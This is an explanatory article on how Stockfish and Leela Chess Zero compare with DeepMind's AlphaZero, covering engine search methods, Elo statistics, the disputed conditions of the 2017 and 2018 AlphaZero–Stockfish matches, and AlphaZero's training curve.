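# How Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero overtook AlphaZero

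## What are these chess programs, and how is their strength measured?

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Engines passed the best human players in the years after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. For two decades, nearly all of them combined rules of thumb from strong players with a very fast search. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced AlphaZero, an engine built differently. It had learned chess in nine hours by playing against itself, and it then beat Stockfish, the strongest open-source engine, without losing any of their 100 games. DeepMind never released AlphaZero or entered it in a tournament. Nine years later, two engines developed by volunteers lead computer chess. They are Stockfish, which has improved greatly, and Leela Chess Zero, a public reconstruction of AlphaZero's method. It is hard to establish how far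 they have passed AlphaZero, because it never played a modern engine and every comparison is indirect.

### The three programs

Stockfish is the oldest of these programs. According to its *About* page, in November 2008 Marco Costalba took the code of Glaurung 2.1, an open-source engine by Tord Romstad, and released a version of it as Stockfish 1.0. Romstad and Joona Kiiski joined the project, and volunteers have since taken over from all three. The licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the program, provided that whoever distributes a version also publishes its full source code. The volunteers released version 19 in September 2026.

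AlphaZero's predecessor, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, reached superhuman strength at Go by training only on games against itself, a method called self-play. AlphaZero applied the same algorithm and network design to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game and supplied the rules, but no opening theory and no advice about what a good position looks like. It first described the program in a 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues). In 2018, the journal *Science* published a longer evaluation, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues). The two papers report different matches under different conditions.

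Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) in January 2018, five weeks after the preprint, as an attempt to recreate AlphaZero in the open. It was based on Leela Zero, a Go program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto that had already copied AlphaGo Zero. The Leela project relies on volunteers to generate training games, which DeepMind had done with thousands of Google's own chips. The volunteers' home computers download the latest network, play games with it and send the games to a central server for training.

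### How Stockfish chose a move in 2017

A chess engine has two parts, an evaluation and a search. The evaluation gives a position a number that indicates which side stands better. The search looks ahead through possible continuations and applies the evaluation to the positions where they end.

Stockfish's evaluation in 2017 was hand-written: people had chosen what to count. Silver and colleagues list the ingredients in the 2017 preprint. They include the value of the pieces (with different values for the middlegame and the endgame), the squares the pieces stand on, how freely they can move, the pawn structure, the safety of the king, and a bonus for owning both bishops. Each ingredient, or feature, has a weight, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The evaluation multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

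v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw

Here s is the position, φ(s) is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. With made-up weights, a position where White is a pawn up (+1.0), has both bishops (+0.3) and has an exposed king (−0.5) scores +0.8.

A sum like this is reliable only in a quiet position. If White's queen has just taken a defended pawn, a plain count puts White a pawn ahead, even though White is about to lose the queen. So before doing the sum, Stockfish ran a small extra search, called the quiescence search, which played out pending captures and similar tactics.

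The main search works backwards from those sums to the position on the board. It takes the highest number among the continuations when it is White's turn and the lowest when it is Black's, on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. This method, called minimax, has to examine a huge number of positions. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking eight half-moves ahead means more than two trillion positions.

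Alpha-beta search gets the same answer as a full search with far less work, because it skips lines that provably cannot change the choice. Suppose the engine has found that move A leaves White 0.3 pawns ahead after Black's best reply. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it tries leaves White a whole pawn behind. Black may have an even better reply, but B is already worse than A, so the engine drops it without looking at the other 34 replies. If the engine always tried the best move first, the search of two trillion positions would shrink to about three million.

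Much of the craft in Stockfish goes into searching moves in the right order. The engine searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, and uses each round to sort the moves for the next. It also remembers which moves refuted others elsewhere in the tree. Besides the safe pruning, Stockfish makes cuts that can be wrong. In null-move pruning, the engine lets one side pass. If that side still stands well, a real move would presumably do even better, so the engine stops searching the line. This reasoning fails in zugzwang, where any move makes things worse, so Stockfish tries to recognise such positions and avoid null-move pruning there. It searches moves late in the order less deeply, and checks and moves without a sensible alternative more deeply. Volunteers use Fishtest, Stockfish's public testing system, to find out whether a given technique improves its play.

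The same position often arises from different orders of moves, so Stockfish stores its search results in a large table, called the transposition table or hash, and looks a position up there before searching it again. The operator decides how much memory the table gets. If it is too small for the speed of the search, the engine overwrites its own results and repeats work. The argument over the 2017 match involves this table. Engines of this type can also use an opening book, a prepared list of good first moves, and endgame tablebases, which hold the perfect move for every position with six pieces or fewer and for some with seven.

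### How AlphaZero chose a move

AlphaZero had none of this apparatus. In place of the hand-written evaluation it had one deep neural network, which Silver and colleagues write as

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The network takes a position s and outputs a policy p and a value v. Its parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The policy gives each move a probability, in effect how likely the move is to be worth searching. The value is the expected result, where −1 is a certain loss, 0 a draw and +1 a certain win.

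The input was a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. Most marked where each type of piece stood in the current position and the seven before it, and the rest held information such as castling rights. The policy covered 4,672 conceivable moves (64 starting squares times 73 kinds of movement), and the program excluded the illegal ones.

AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead of alpha-beta search. MCTS grows a tree towards promising moves and averages the evaluations it finds there. Leela works the same way, and Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* explains the procedure. The program starts from the position on the board and follows one move after another down the tree until it reaches a position it has not evaluated. The network evaluates that position once, and the program uses the new value to update the running average at every position along the path. It repeats this many thousands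 of times, then plays the move it has visited most.

Everything depends on which move to follow at each step. The rule is to take the one with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value found so far below that move and U is a bonus for exploring:

U = c · P · √M / (1 + N)

P is the probability the policy gives this move, N counts the visits to the move, M counts the visits to the position before the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

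Some invented numbers show the balance. In this example c is 1.25, the starting value among the AlphaZero settings that a member of DeepMind's team posted in the forum thread *Alphazero news*. A position has had 100 visits, 80 of them to move A, which has an average value of 0.10 and a policy probability of 50%. Its bonus is 1.25 × 0.5 × 10 / 81, about 0.08, for a total of 0.18. Move B has had only 4 visits, with an average value of 0.05 and a policy probability of 10%. Its bonus is 1.25 × 0.1 × 10 / 5, or 0.25, for a total of 0.30. The next visit goes to B, although A has the higher average so far. If further visits to B return low values, its average falls, its bonus shrinks with every visit, and the search goes back to A.

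### How the network learned

The parameters θ started out random, so AlphaZero's first games were nonsense. Training then ran in a loop. For every move of a self-play game the program ran 800 of these passes through the tree, which took about 40 milliseconds, and picked a move in proportion to the visit counts, with some random noise to make it try moves it would otherwise neglect. When the game ended, each of its positions became a training example with two targets: the result z (−1, 0 or +1), and the list π of the shares of visits that the search had given to each move. The training then adjusted θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

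l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term penalises a policy that disagrees with the search. If the search spent 70% of its visits on a move that the policy had rated at 10%, that move adds −0.7 × log 0.1, or about 1.6. If the policy had rated it at 70%, the move would add only 0.25. The last term discourages extreme parameter values. It is the sum of the squares of all the parameters times a small constant c (a different c from the one in the search). The settings on the forum list this constant as weight decay, with a value of 0.0001.

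The loop works because the search plays better than the network does alone. The search starts from the network's initial assessment of a position and corrects it by looking ahead. Training moves the network's assessment towards the corrected one, so the next search starts from a better assessment and corrects it further. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network replaced the old one only after it had won more than 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped that check and continually updated a single network. Over nine hours, 5,000 TPUs (Google's own chips for neural-network arithmetic) generated its 44 million training games of chess in parallel.

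### Why average?

AlphaZero examines far fewer positions than Stockfish. According to the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. At a minute per move, as in that year's match, AlphaZero would search about 4.8 million positions and Stockfish 4.2 billion. (The 2018 Science paper gives 60,000 and 60 million per second.) Silver and colleagues credit the network with directing AlphaZero's search to a few promising lines. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the Science paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) quote the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who said that traditional engines make few obvious mistakes but can drift in positions that have no concrete solution to calculate.

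According to Silver and colleagues, DeepMind did not combine both advantages by using its network in an alpha-beta search because a deep network evaluates positions well but makes erratic errors. Minimax always takes the highest or lowest value, so it tends to pick the positions the network has misjudged most and carry those errors up to the root. Averaging the values lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

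For example, suppose ten replies are all truly worth 0 and a network's estimates are typically off by 0.1 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.15 too high on average, while their mean will typically be off by about 0.03.

The history up to 2017 fitted this account. Chess programs with MCTS and no deep network had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs, and alpha-beta programs with neural networks had been too slow to compete with those using hand-written evaluations. However, the preprint only proposes this explanation and reports no match in which the same network ran under both searches. The explanation was also less general than it sounded. In 2020, Stockfish became much stronger when its developers combined its alpha-beta search with a small, fast neural network of the type known as NNUE.

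### The Elo scale

The usual measure of strength is the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players. Only differences on it have a meaning. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 0.64. Read backwards, 64 points from 100 games is a lead of 100. A lead of 200 means an expected score of 76%, and level players expect 50%. (In the 2017 preprint the formula has e in place of 10, which would make a 100-point lead worth only 56%. This looks like a slip, since the usual version has 10.)

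An Elo rating depends on the opponents, thinking time, hardware and starting positions used to measure it. Draws matter most at the top level. If one engine wins 10 games out of 100 against another and draws the other 90, it scores 55 points, which translates into a lead of only 35 Elo even though it never lost. According to the 2018 Science paper, the many draws in high-level chess compress the Elo scale in this way compared with shogi or Go. A small Elo gap between two chess engines can therefore correspond to a large difference in how often each beats the other, and equal gaps don't necessarily represent equal improvements if the share of draws has changed in between.

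### Tournaments, set openings and game pairs

The best-known public test is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which began in 2010. The chess site Chessdom now runs it and broadcasts the games live around the clock. Engines compete in a ladder of divisions, and the top two in the highest division meet in a superfinal of 100 games, all of which are played even if the match is decided early. Chess enthusiasts often treat TCEC as the unofficial world championship for engines, and the version of Stockfish that DeepMind played in 2017 had won it the year before. In 2026, Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reported that Stockfish had won Season 29 by 59 points to 41 against Reckless, a newcomer by Arseniy Surkov, for its twelfth season title in a row. Leela, the usual opponent, did not reach the final.

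By the formula above, a 59–41 score corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo points. But a hundred games is a small sample, and the margin of error is around 55 points either way, assuming the games are independent.

In such events, the organisers choose the first moves of each game. TCEC's organisers explain in their notes on openings that many programs play a given position the same way every time, so two of them starting from the normal opening position would repeat the same few games. In one test of 100 games between leading engines, 88 fell into five codes of the standard catalogue of openings. The organisers often choose openings that favour one side, which produces fewer draws than a balanced start would.

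The engines play each opening twice with colours swapped, so that a lopsided opening doesn't favour one engine. Under the TCEC superfinal rules, they play 50 openings, with the first in games 1 and 2, the second in games 3 and 4, and so on. Two games with the same opening make a game pair. If each engine wins with the favoured colour, the pair is tied. An engine that wins with the favoured colour and draws with the other wins the pair 1.5 to 0.5.

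Counting game pairs instead of single games can make a lead look much larger. The site Next Chess Move plays each new development version of Stockfish against Stockfish 15, from 2022. In one batch of 500 games, listed in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), the new version won 223, lost 43 and drew 234, scoring 68% of the points, a lead of 131 Elo. Sorted into 250 pairs, the same games give 182 pairs won, 5 lost and 63 level. Treating each pair as one game in the Elo formula gives a lead of 307.

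Both figures correctly describe the same 500 games. The pair figure is more sensitive because it excludes wins that came from the opening, but it can't be compared with an ordinary rating. Analyzing the games in pairs also makes the ordinary figure more precise. Next Chess Move gives the lead of 131 a margin of about 13 points either way, compared with about 22 if the same games were counted individually. Stockfish's developers now report both kinds of result when they announce a release. For version 19, they reported a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and more than three times as many game pairs won as lost.

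### Processors and graphics chips

A fair match should give both engines equal hardware, but nobody knows exactly what counts as equal for these two kinds of engine. An alpha-beta search makes many small, branching decisions, which an ordinary processor does well. A large neural network repeats the same multiplications on huge blocks of numbers, which suits a graphics chip or a TPU. Silver and colleagues point out in the 2018 Science paper that the Stockfish AlphaZero played couldn't use a graphics chip. AlphaZero would have run very slowly on an ordinary processor. If both engines run on the same machine, one of them leaves the expensive part idle.

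DeepMind let each program run on the hardware it was designed for. In the Science paper's matches, Stockfish had 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC final, and AlphaZero had four first-generation TPUs as well as 44 cores. Silver and colleagues compare the speed of one of those TPUs to that of a Titan V, a graphics card then on sale to the public, but note that the two architectures are not directly comparable. One could instead match the machines by price or electricity use, and each choice gives a different answer. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, argued at the time that ignoring power consumption treats the graphics chip's contribution as free.

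Tournament organisers have had to decide for themselves how many processor cores to match against how many graphics chips. Chess.com, which started its own championship in 2018, announced in *Live Now* that engines of Stockfish's type would get 48 cores and those of Leela's type four Tesla V100 graphics chips with 16 cores. Around the end of 2020, TCEC set 88 cores against four V100s. According to John Kominek's reply to Domagała in *What hardware is used for chess engine games*, TCEC used separate computers for the two kinds of engine until Season 23, in 2022, when it moved them onto one machine. None of these ratios is wrong, but a different one could have changed the winner of a close match.

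Rating lists adjust thinking time to compensate for differences in speed between the CPUs that engines run on. Volunteers for CCRL, a long-running list, test on many different home computers. They time a fixed Stockfish 10 benchmark on each machine and scale the thinking time to match an Intel i7-4770K, as Banks (2026) explains in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. The benchmark measures only CPUs, so it cannot convert a minute on four TPUs into an equivalent time on 44 CPU cores.

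## How clearly did AlphaZero beat Stockfish?

DeepMind reported matches against Stockfish in 2017 and 2018, and AlphaZero won every match in which both programs had the same thinking time. It won the first 64 points to 36, but critics immediately complained that the conditions had weakened Stockfish. DeepMind addressed most of those complaints in 2018, and AlphaZero's lead fell from about 100 Elo points to about 52.

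### The 2017 match

The programs played 100 games from the normal starting position, with one minute per move. Stockfish 8 ran on 64 threads (parallel streams of computation) with a 1 GB hash table, and AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 of its 50 games with White and 3 of its 50 with Black. Silver and colleagues printed ten of the games in the preprint, all of them AlphaZero wins.

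With only 100 games, the margin of error on AlphaZero's 100-point Elo lead is about 33 points either way, assuming the games were independent.

DeepMind also ran twelve 100-game matches, each from a popular human opening that had occurred more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero won all twelve matches. Over the 1,200 games it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24 (2%), which is 61% of the points, or a lead of about 78 Elo. An engine that loses 2% of its games has about a 13% chance of going undefeated in 100, so AlphaZero's undefeated record in the main match is less remarkable than it looks.

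Many grandmasters were impressed, but the reaction among programmers was more mixed. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, sent Chess.com a long comment, which Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Romstad called the match results "not particularly meaningful" because of the way DeepMind had set up Stockfish, and predicted a much higher share of draws under normal conditions. The Chessprogramming wiki lists an "Open letter to Google DeepMind" by Michael Stembera, dated a week after the preprint.

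### Thinking time and memory

Romstad first objected to the time control, which gave the engines exactly one minute for every move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it identify the critical moments of a game and use more time on them. With a fixed minute per move, it could not save time on obvious replies for difficult ones, and Romstad expected this to weaken it significantly.

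He also objected that 64 threads was far more than anyone had seriously tested, and that the hash was much too small for so many threads. The hash size might have mattered because a 1 GB table has only about a quarter of a byte for each of the 4.2 billion positions Stockfish searched in a minute, so Stockfish must have been constantly overwriting its own results.

Nobody had shown how much this had weakened Stockfish, though. In the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, one poster asked whether anyone had measured the benefit of a larger hash. The poster also asked how much AlphaZero would gain from an opening book and from managing its own time, since the fixed minute per move had restricted both programs. Eelco de Groot replied that Stockfish might have lost the same games under better conditions because its evaluation had holes. Grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave had noticed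 something similar in the published games, and told Chess.com that Stockfish would rate its position as fine for about 20 moves, and then things would go wrong very quickly. More memory and better use of the clock would help an engine look further ahead, but they would not change how it evaluates positions.

DeepMind's 2018 match resolved all three complaints by copying the conditions of the TCEC final that Stockfish had won in 2016. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, which Matthew Lai, a member of the AlphaZero team, confirmed in *Alphazero news* was the time limit used in that final. That allowed more than three minutes a move over a 60-move game, and the programs could divide the time as they liked. Stockfish ran 44 threads on 44 processor cores, with endgame tablebases and a 32 GB hash. The hash provided about nine bytes for each position Stockfish searched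 in a minute, nearly forty times as much as in 2017.

AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, drew 839 and lost 6. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, gives the score as 574.5 to 425.5. That is 57.45% of the points, which works out as

400 × log₁₀(0.5745 / 0.4255) ≈ 52 Elo

with a margin of error of about 8 points either way if the games were independent. ChessBase, a chess software company that also publishes news, reported the result as "+104 Elo". That can't be right, because a lead of 104 would have meant about 645 points. The figure happens to be twice the correct one. ChessBase also gave Stockfish's 2017 hash as 32 MB, where the preprint has 1 GB.

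As Romstad predicted, the share of draws rose, from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's lead fell by half, which is more than chance alone would easily explain. It is unclear how much of this drop of about 50 Elo points came from correcting Stockfish's bad 2017 settings, because longer thinking time tends to produce more draws whoever is playing, and DeepMind had also trained a new version of AlphaZero. No published match isolates the effect of the hash, the threads or the clock.

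The Elo figure also doesn't show how one-sided the decisive games were. AlphaZero won 26 games for each one it lost. At its 2018 loss rate, it would finish a 100-game match without losing a game more than half the time.

### Which version of Stockfish lost?

Romstad's other complaint was that Stockfish 8 was already a year old. By December 2017 the public could download a stronger version.

Chess.com's report, *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), names Stockfish 8 as the opponent in the 1,000 games, but other descriptions can give the impression that DeepMind used a newer version. A later update to the article reads as if "the match" had been against the development version of 13 January 2018, which Chess.com equates with Stockfish 9. The Chessprogramming wiki lists several opponents for the 1,000 games, including Stockfish 8, the January development version and Stockfish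 9.

AlphaZero's score of 155 wins to 6 was against Stockfish 8, the same version as in the first match. In the Science paper, Silver and colleagues write that they played the chess match against the Stockfish that had won TCEC in 2016. They describe the games against the newest development version as additional matches, and the date 13 January 2018 appears only in a note about those. The headings in the game records they released also name Stockfish 8 and give the date 18 January 2018.

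DeepMind answered the complaint about Stockfish's age by testing AlphaZero against a version from January 2018, but it reported this match in much less detail. According to the Science paper, AlphaZero won "by a large margin". The paper shows the result as a bar chart, without the score. In *Alphazero news*, Lai described this version as very close to Stockfish 9 and the result as very similar to the one against Stockfish 8.

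A stronger Stockfish did no better, which Lai explained by saying that a program always gains more against its own earlier version than against other opponents. A new version exploits exactly the mistakes that its predecessor makes, and a very different engine may not make them. Kai Laskos, a forum member who tested engines himself, distrusted the result because all the games had started from the normal opening position. His doubt about how much games from a single position can show also applies to the 1,000-game match.

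Still, the one-year age difference does not seem to have decided the first match. But AlphaZero never played Stockfish 10, which came out shortly before the Science paper.

### The missing opening book

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top grandmasters, objected most strongly to the lack of an opening book. Klein (2017), in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, reported that Nakamura called the match "dishonest", on the grounds that Stockfish needs a book to play at its best. He didn't think a book would have changed the winner, only the size of the win. "God himself could not beat Stockfish 75 percent of the time" with White, he said, unless Stockfish had some handicap. (AlphaZero had won half of its games with White and drawn the rest, which is 75% of the points.)

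Larry Kaufman of Komodo gave a better reason for the same complaint. AlphaZero had no opening book either, but he pointed out that it had in effect built its own, because its training games had taught its network which first moves tend to work. Stockfish had to work out its opening moves during the games.

In 2018 DeepMind had AlphaZero play a match against a variant of Stockfish that used a strong opening book called Cerebellum. The book recommends one best move in each position, and AlphaZero normally plays the move its search has visited most, so the two might have repeated the same opening over and over. To prevent this, DeepMind made AlphaZero choose its early moves partly at random. Lai explained in *Alphazero news* that for the first 30 half-moves, AlphaZero could pick any move whose value was within one percentage point of the best. If the best move had a value of 0.80, for example,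 it could play any move valued at 0.79 or higher.

AlphaZero won this match too, but it lost more games. A participant in *Alphazero news* estimated Stockfish's results with White from the bars in the paper's chart. Without the book, Stockfish won about 1% of these games, drew 95% and lost 4%. With the book, it won 9%, drew 73% and lost 18%. Stockfish won many more games with the book, but its score with White fell from about 48.5% to 45.5%. With Black, the book raised its score by roughly the same amount.

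Stockfish lost more often with White when it used a good opening book, and Lai speculated that this was because AlphaZero's varied moves took it out of the book early. He also noted that some positions may suit one program much better than the other, so a book that works well against engines like Stockfish may not work against AlphaZero.

Laskos thought the test was unfair because all the variety came from AlphaZero, which chose among moves it rated almost equal to the best. He wanted Stockfish to use a book of varied openings while AlphaZero always played its preferred moves. Lai replied that critics would then have complained that Stockfish was playing inferior openings. He argued that DeepMind had chosen to weaken AlphaZero because the alternative would have weakened Stockfish.

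Lai has the stronger argument about fairness, because a program that sometimes has to play its second-best move is at a disadvantage, even if a small one. But that does not make the match a good measure of how the programs compare across a wide range of openings. DeepMind also never released the full set of games, so nobody outside the company could check how varied they were. It released 110 games from the 1,000-game match and 100 from a match with openings that TCEC had used. Lai wrote that the decision not to release them all was above his pay grade.

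### How much did the openings matter?

Laskos illustrated his doubts about using a single starting position with an extreme case. Suppose two engines always play the same way, and one wins with White and draws with Black. It scores 1.5 points in two games and 1,500 in 2,000. The statistical margin of error is tiny after 2,000 games, but the last 1,998 only repeat the first two and add no information.

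Stockfish's moves vary a little even from the same position, because its threads run in parallel and don't finish in exactly the same order each time. Lai wrote that DeepMind did not usually get identical games, but that it had not looked closely at how similar they were. He added that similarity is hard to measure, because two games can differ only in a few irrelevant details. The calculation behind the margin of error of 8 Elo points for the 1,000-game match treats every game as independent evidence, so the true uncertainty must be larger.

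There is a better test in the match from the TCEC openings of 2016, since the organisers had picked these for variety. The Science paper describes the result as another convincing win. Readers of the *Alphazero news* thread counted 17 wins, 75 draws and 8 losses for AlphaZero, which is 54.5% of the points and a lead of about 31 Elo. This is the closest of the results with exact scores, all of them against Stockfish 8:

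| Match | Games | AlphaZero won–drew–lost | Score | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, normal start | 100 | 28–72–0 | 64% | 100 ± 33 |
| 2017, twelve human openings | 1,200 | 290–886–24 | 61.1% | 78 ± 10 |
| 2018, normal start | 1,000 | 155–839–6 | 57.45% | 52 ± 8 |
| 2018, TCEC openings | 100 | 17–75–8 | 54.5% | 31 ± 34 |

The margins of error again assume independent games. On that assumption, the match from the TCEC openings doesn't quite rule out on its own that the two programs were equally strong. If AlphaZero played each opening with both colours, as engines do at TCEC, the true margin of error is somewhat smaller. The 100 released games may not be the whole match, since one reader estimated from the paper's chart that AlphaZero scored about 57%.

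One of the eight losses took only 22 moves. AlphaZero had Black in a French Defence, and the set opening made it accept a pawn sacrifice that opened a file towards its side of the board. AlphaZero was weakest in this type of position. According to Lai, it often lost to surprising tactics that Stockfish found but AlphaZero missed because it searched too few positions.

DeepMind and its critics interpreted the smaller lead differently. Silver and colleagues noted that both programs evaluated many of the TCEC openings as unbalanced, and so both lost more games. As an extreme example, Lai said that if every opening gave one side a 95% chance of winning, two strong engines would score about the same against each other even if one were 500 Elo points better. Laskos answered that earlier TCEC finals had used openings of this sort and still produced larger margins between engines that were closer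 in strength.

Lai's argument is sound but incomplete. Unbalanced openings can hide a real difference in strength, so a lead of 31 Elo there may represent as much superiority as a larger lead elsewhere. But they can also reveal a difference, because a balanced position between two such engines usually ends in a draw. The Elo figures can't separate these two effects, though they do show that AlphaZero's advantage was smallest when someone else chose the first moves.

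The result from the twelve human openings looks much better for AlphaZero. DeepMind repeated that test in 2018, and AlphaZero again beat Stockfish in each opening. Laskos suspected that these openings happened to favour AlphaZero. Lai replied that DeepMind had taken the twelve most popular, so any advantage there meant that AlphaZero played the common human openings better. That is a fair defence against the charge of picking convenient positions, but twelve openings are a small set, and AlphaZero had often played all of them in its training games.

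### Was the hardware fair?

Nakamura also objected that AlphaZero had been running on "the Google super computer" while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. He was wrong about both machines. Google used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games, but AlphaZero used only four in the match. Stockfish searched 70 million positions per second, which a laptop could not have done.

Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans" because the two programs worked so differently and AlphaZero used custom hardware that nobody could buy. He still found two superhuman programs with such different methods much more exciting than another engine of the usual kind that was slightly better.

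In 2018 ChessBase estimated that AlphaZero's four TPUs were equivalent to about $4,800 worth of graphics cards. DeepMind had compared a TPU to a Titan V, which performed almost the same as Nvidia's new $1,200 RTX 2080 Ti. One forum member thought that two such cards would be enough to match the four TPUs. Lai said that most of the 44 processor cores in AlphaZero's machine were idle during play.

Forum participants still disagreed about whether the hardware was fair. In *Alphazero news*, Laskos accepted it as fair, though he criticized much else in DeepMind's tests. Another participant calculated that Stockfish should have had about 100 cores instead of 44 for a fair match against AlphaZero's chips.

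The most useful evidence comes from a test in which DeepMind cut AlphaZero's thinking time but left Stockfish its full three hours. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time. Chess.com reported that Stockfish 8 scored more points only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth as much time.

Giving an engine a tenth of the time has roughly the same effect as running it on a machine a tenth as fast, because either way it examines only a tenth as many positions. AlphaZero could therefore have beaten Stockfish with the equivalent of less than half a Titan V. If a fair match required 100 cores for Stockfish, its machine was too slow by a factor of a little over two, but AlphaZero won with a tenth of the time, a handicap more than four times as large. A different conversion between TPUs and processor cores would change the margin, but the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of more than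 ten to change the winner.

This conclusion holds only for the conditions of that test, apparently the normal starting position and Stockfish 8 without a book. DeepMind addressed its critics' objections mostly one at a time, with matches against a newer Stockfish, against Stockfish with a book, from the TCEC openings and with less time for AlphaZero, but it reported none that combined these changes. In the games from the TCEC openings, AlphaZero led by only about 31 Elo with its full time and all four TPUs, and a handicap much smaller than a factor of ten might have erased that lead.

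## Was AlphaZero held back by its short training?

Most of the evidence suggests that longer training would not have made AlphaZero far stronger. Its nine-hour training run is a common explanation for why other engines overtook it, because it passed Stockfish after only four hours and might seem likely to have improved greatly over a few months. But AlphaZero made nearly all its progress early in the run, and when DeepMind later trained the same kind of program for more than twice as many steps, the new version did about as well against Stockfish 8 as the original. The size and design of AlphaZero's network probably limited it more, and so did DeepMind's decision to stop working on its playing strength.

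### Five years of computing in nine hours

While the 5,000 TPUs played the training games, 64 newer TPUs adjusted the network in 700,000 steps, each using 4,096 positions from recent games. That is 2.9 billion positions, or about 65 for each of the 44 million games.

Nine hours is only the time that passed on the clock. The computing effort is

5,000 chips × 9 hours = 45,000 chip-hours ≈ 5 chip-years

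A single TPU would have needed about five years to play AlphaZero's 44 million training games, and the four TPUs that AlphaZero used in its matches would have needed about 15 months. The published figures are consistent. Dividing 45,000 chip-hours by 44 million games gives 3.7 seconds per game, which at 40 milliseconds per move is about 92 half-moves, a normal length for a chess game. The 64 chips that trained the network added only 24 chip-days, so nearly all the computation went into playing games.

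This makes training times hard to compare between projects. In April 2018, a participant in a Leela forum thread started by Jukes (2018), *AZ vs LZ Graph Comparison*, estimated that Leela's volunteers had played 10 million games in two months, and that AlphaZero's chips could play that many in about two hours. The shorter run of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program, took three days, eight times as long as AlphaZero's nine hours of chess training. Measured in thinking time, the gap is smaller. The slides *AlphaZero Results* list about eight years for that Go run and roughly five for AlphaZero's chess.

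*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style program trained from scratch in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. With 100,000 searches per move, which Braun estimates at under five seconds, it reached a rating of 3,251 against a set of handicapped Stockfish 13 opponents. That rating can't be compared with AlphaZero's, because the opponents and conditions were different. The run took nearly seven times as long as AlphaZero's, but that doesn't show that its training was more thorough, because it used far fewer chips.

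### What the learning curve shows

During training, DeepMind played successive versions of AlphaZero against each other and against Stockfish 8 at one second per move, and plotted their ratings. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after about 300,000 steps, or four hours. The remaining 400,000 steps, more than half of the training, added little. Silver and colleagues published the curve without the underlying numbers, but it is nearly flat over these steps, a little above the line for Stockfish. Draws compress the Elo scale, which may partly explain the flatness.

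Judging roughly from the 2017 match, AlphaZero probably gained less than 100 Elo points in those last five hours. It was level with Stockfish at 300,000 steps, and the finished program led by about 100 points at one minute per move. Its lead at one second per move was probably smaller, since Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero benefited more than Stockfish from extra thinking time.

The curve rose much faster earlier on. Jukes noticed that AlphaZero seemed stuck at a rating in the mid-2000s before it shot up into the 3000s, as if it had "discovered" something. Another forum member attributed the jump to a cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters. DeepMind made the cut at 100,000 steps, almost exactly when the jump came. With a high learning rate, the parameters keep overshooting good values. When the rate falls, they can settle,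 and the network often improves abruptly. AlphaZero's shogi curve has a similar jump at the same step, which suggests the cause wasn't a discovery about chess.

DeepMind cut the rate by a factor of ten on three occasions. The settings that Lai posted in *Alphazero news* give the exact steps, and the hours below assume that training ran at a constant speed:

| Steps | Hours into the run | Learning rate | AlphaZero's rating |
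|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100,000 | 0–1.3 | 0.2 | Climbs, then stalls in the mid-2000s |
| 100,000–300,000 | 1.3–3.9 | 0.02 | Jumps into the 3000s and reaches Stockfish's level |
| 300,000–500,000 | 3.9–6.4 | 0.002 | Changes little |
| 500,000–700,000 | 6.4–9 | 0.0002 | Changes little |

So the flat end of the curve doesn't prove that AlphaZero had nothing left to learn. By then the learning rate was a thousandth of its starting value, so the network could change only slowly. Another month of training at that rate would probably have gained very little, but keeping the rate higher for longer might have done better. The forum member who explained the jump also thought there could be good reasons not to lower Leela's rate yet, even though lowering it might have raised its rating.

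### The hundredfold footnote

People who think DeepMind stopped training AlphaZero too early can point to a footnote in the 2017 preprint. Silver and colleagues write there that two earlier Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, had ultimately trained for "100 times this length of time", and that the team did not reproduce that effort.

The footnote is about Go. It is attached to a sentence that ends with AlphaZero passing AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, after eight hours of training. According to *AlphaZero Results*, AlphaGo Zero's longer run took 40 days, which is 120 times as long as eight hours but only 28 times as long as AlphaZero's full 34-hour Go run. "This length of time" therefore probably means the eight hours. The preprint makes no similar comparison for chess, where DeepMind had no earlier program.

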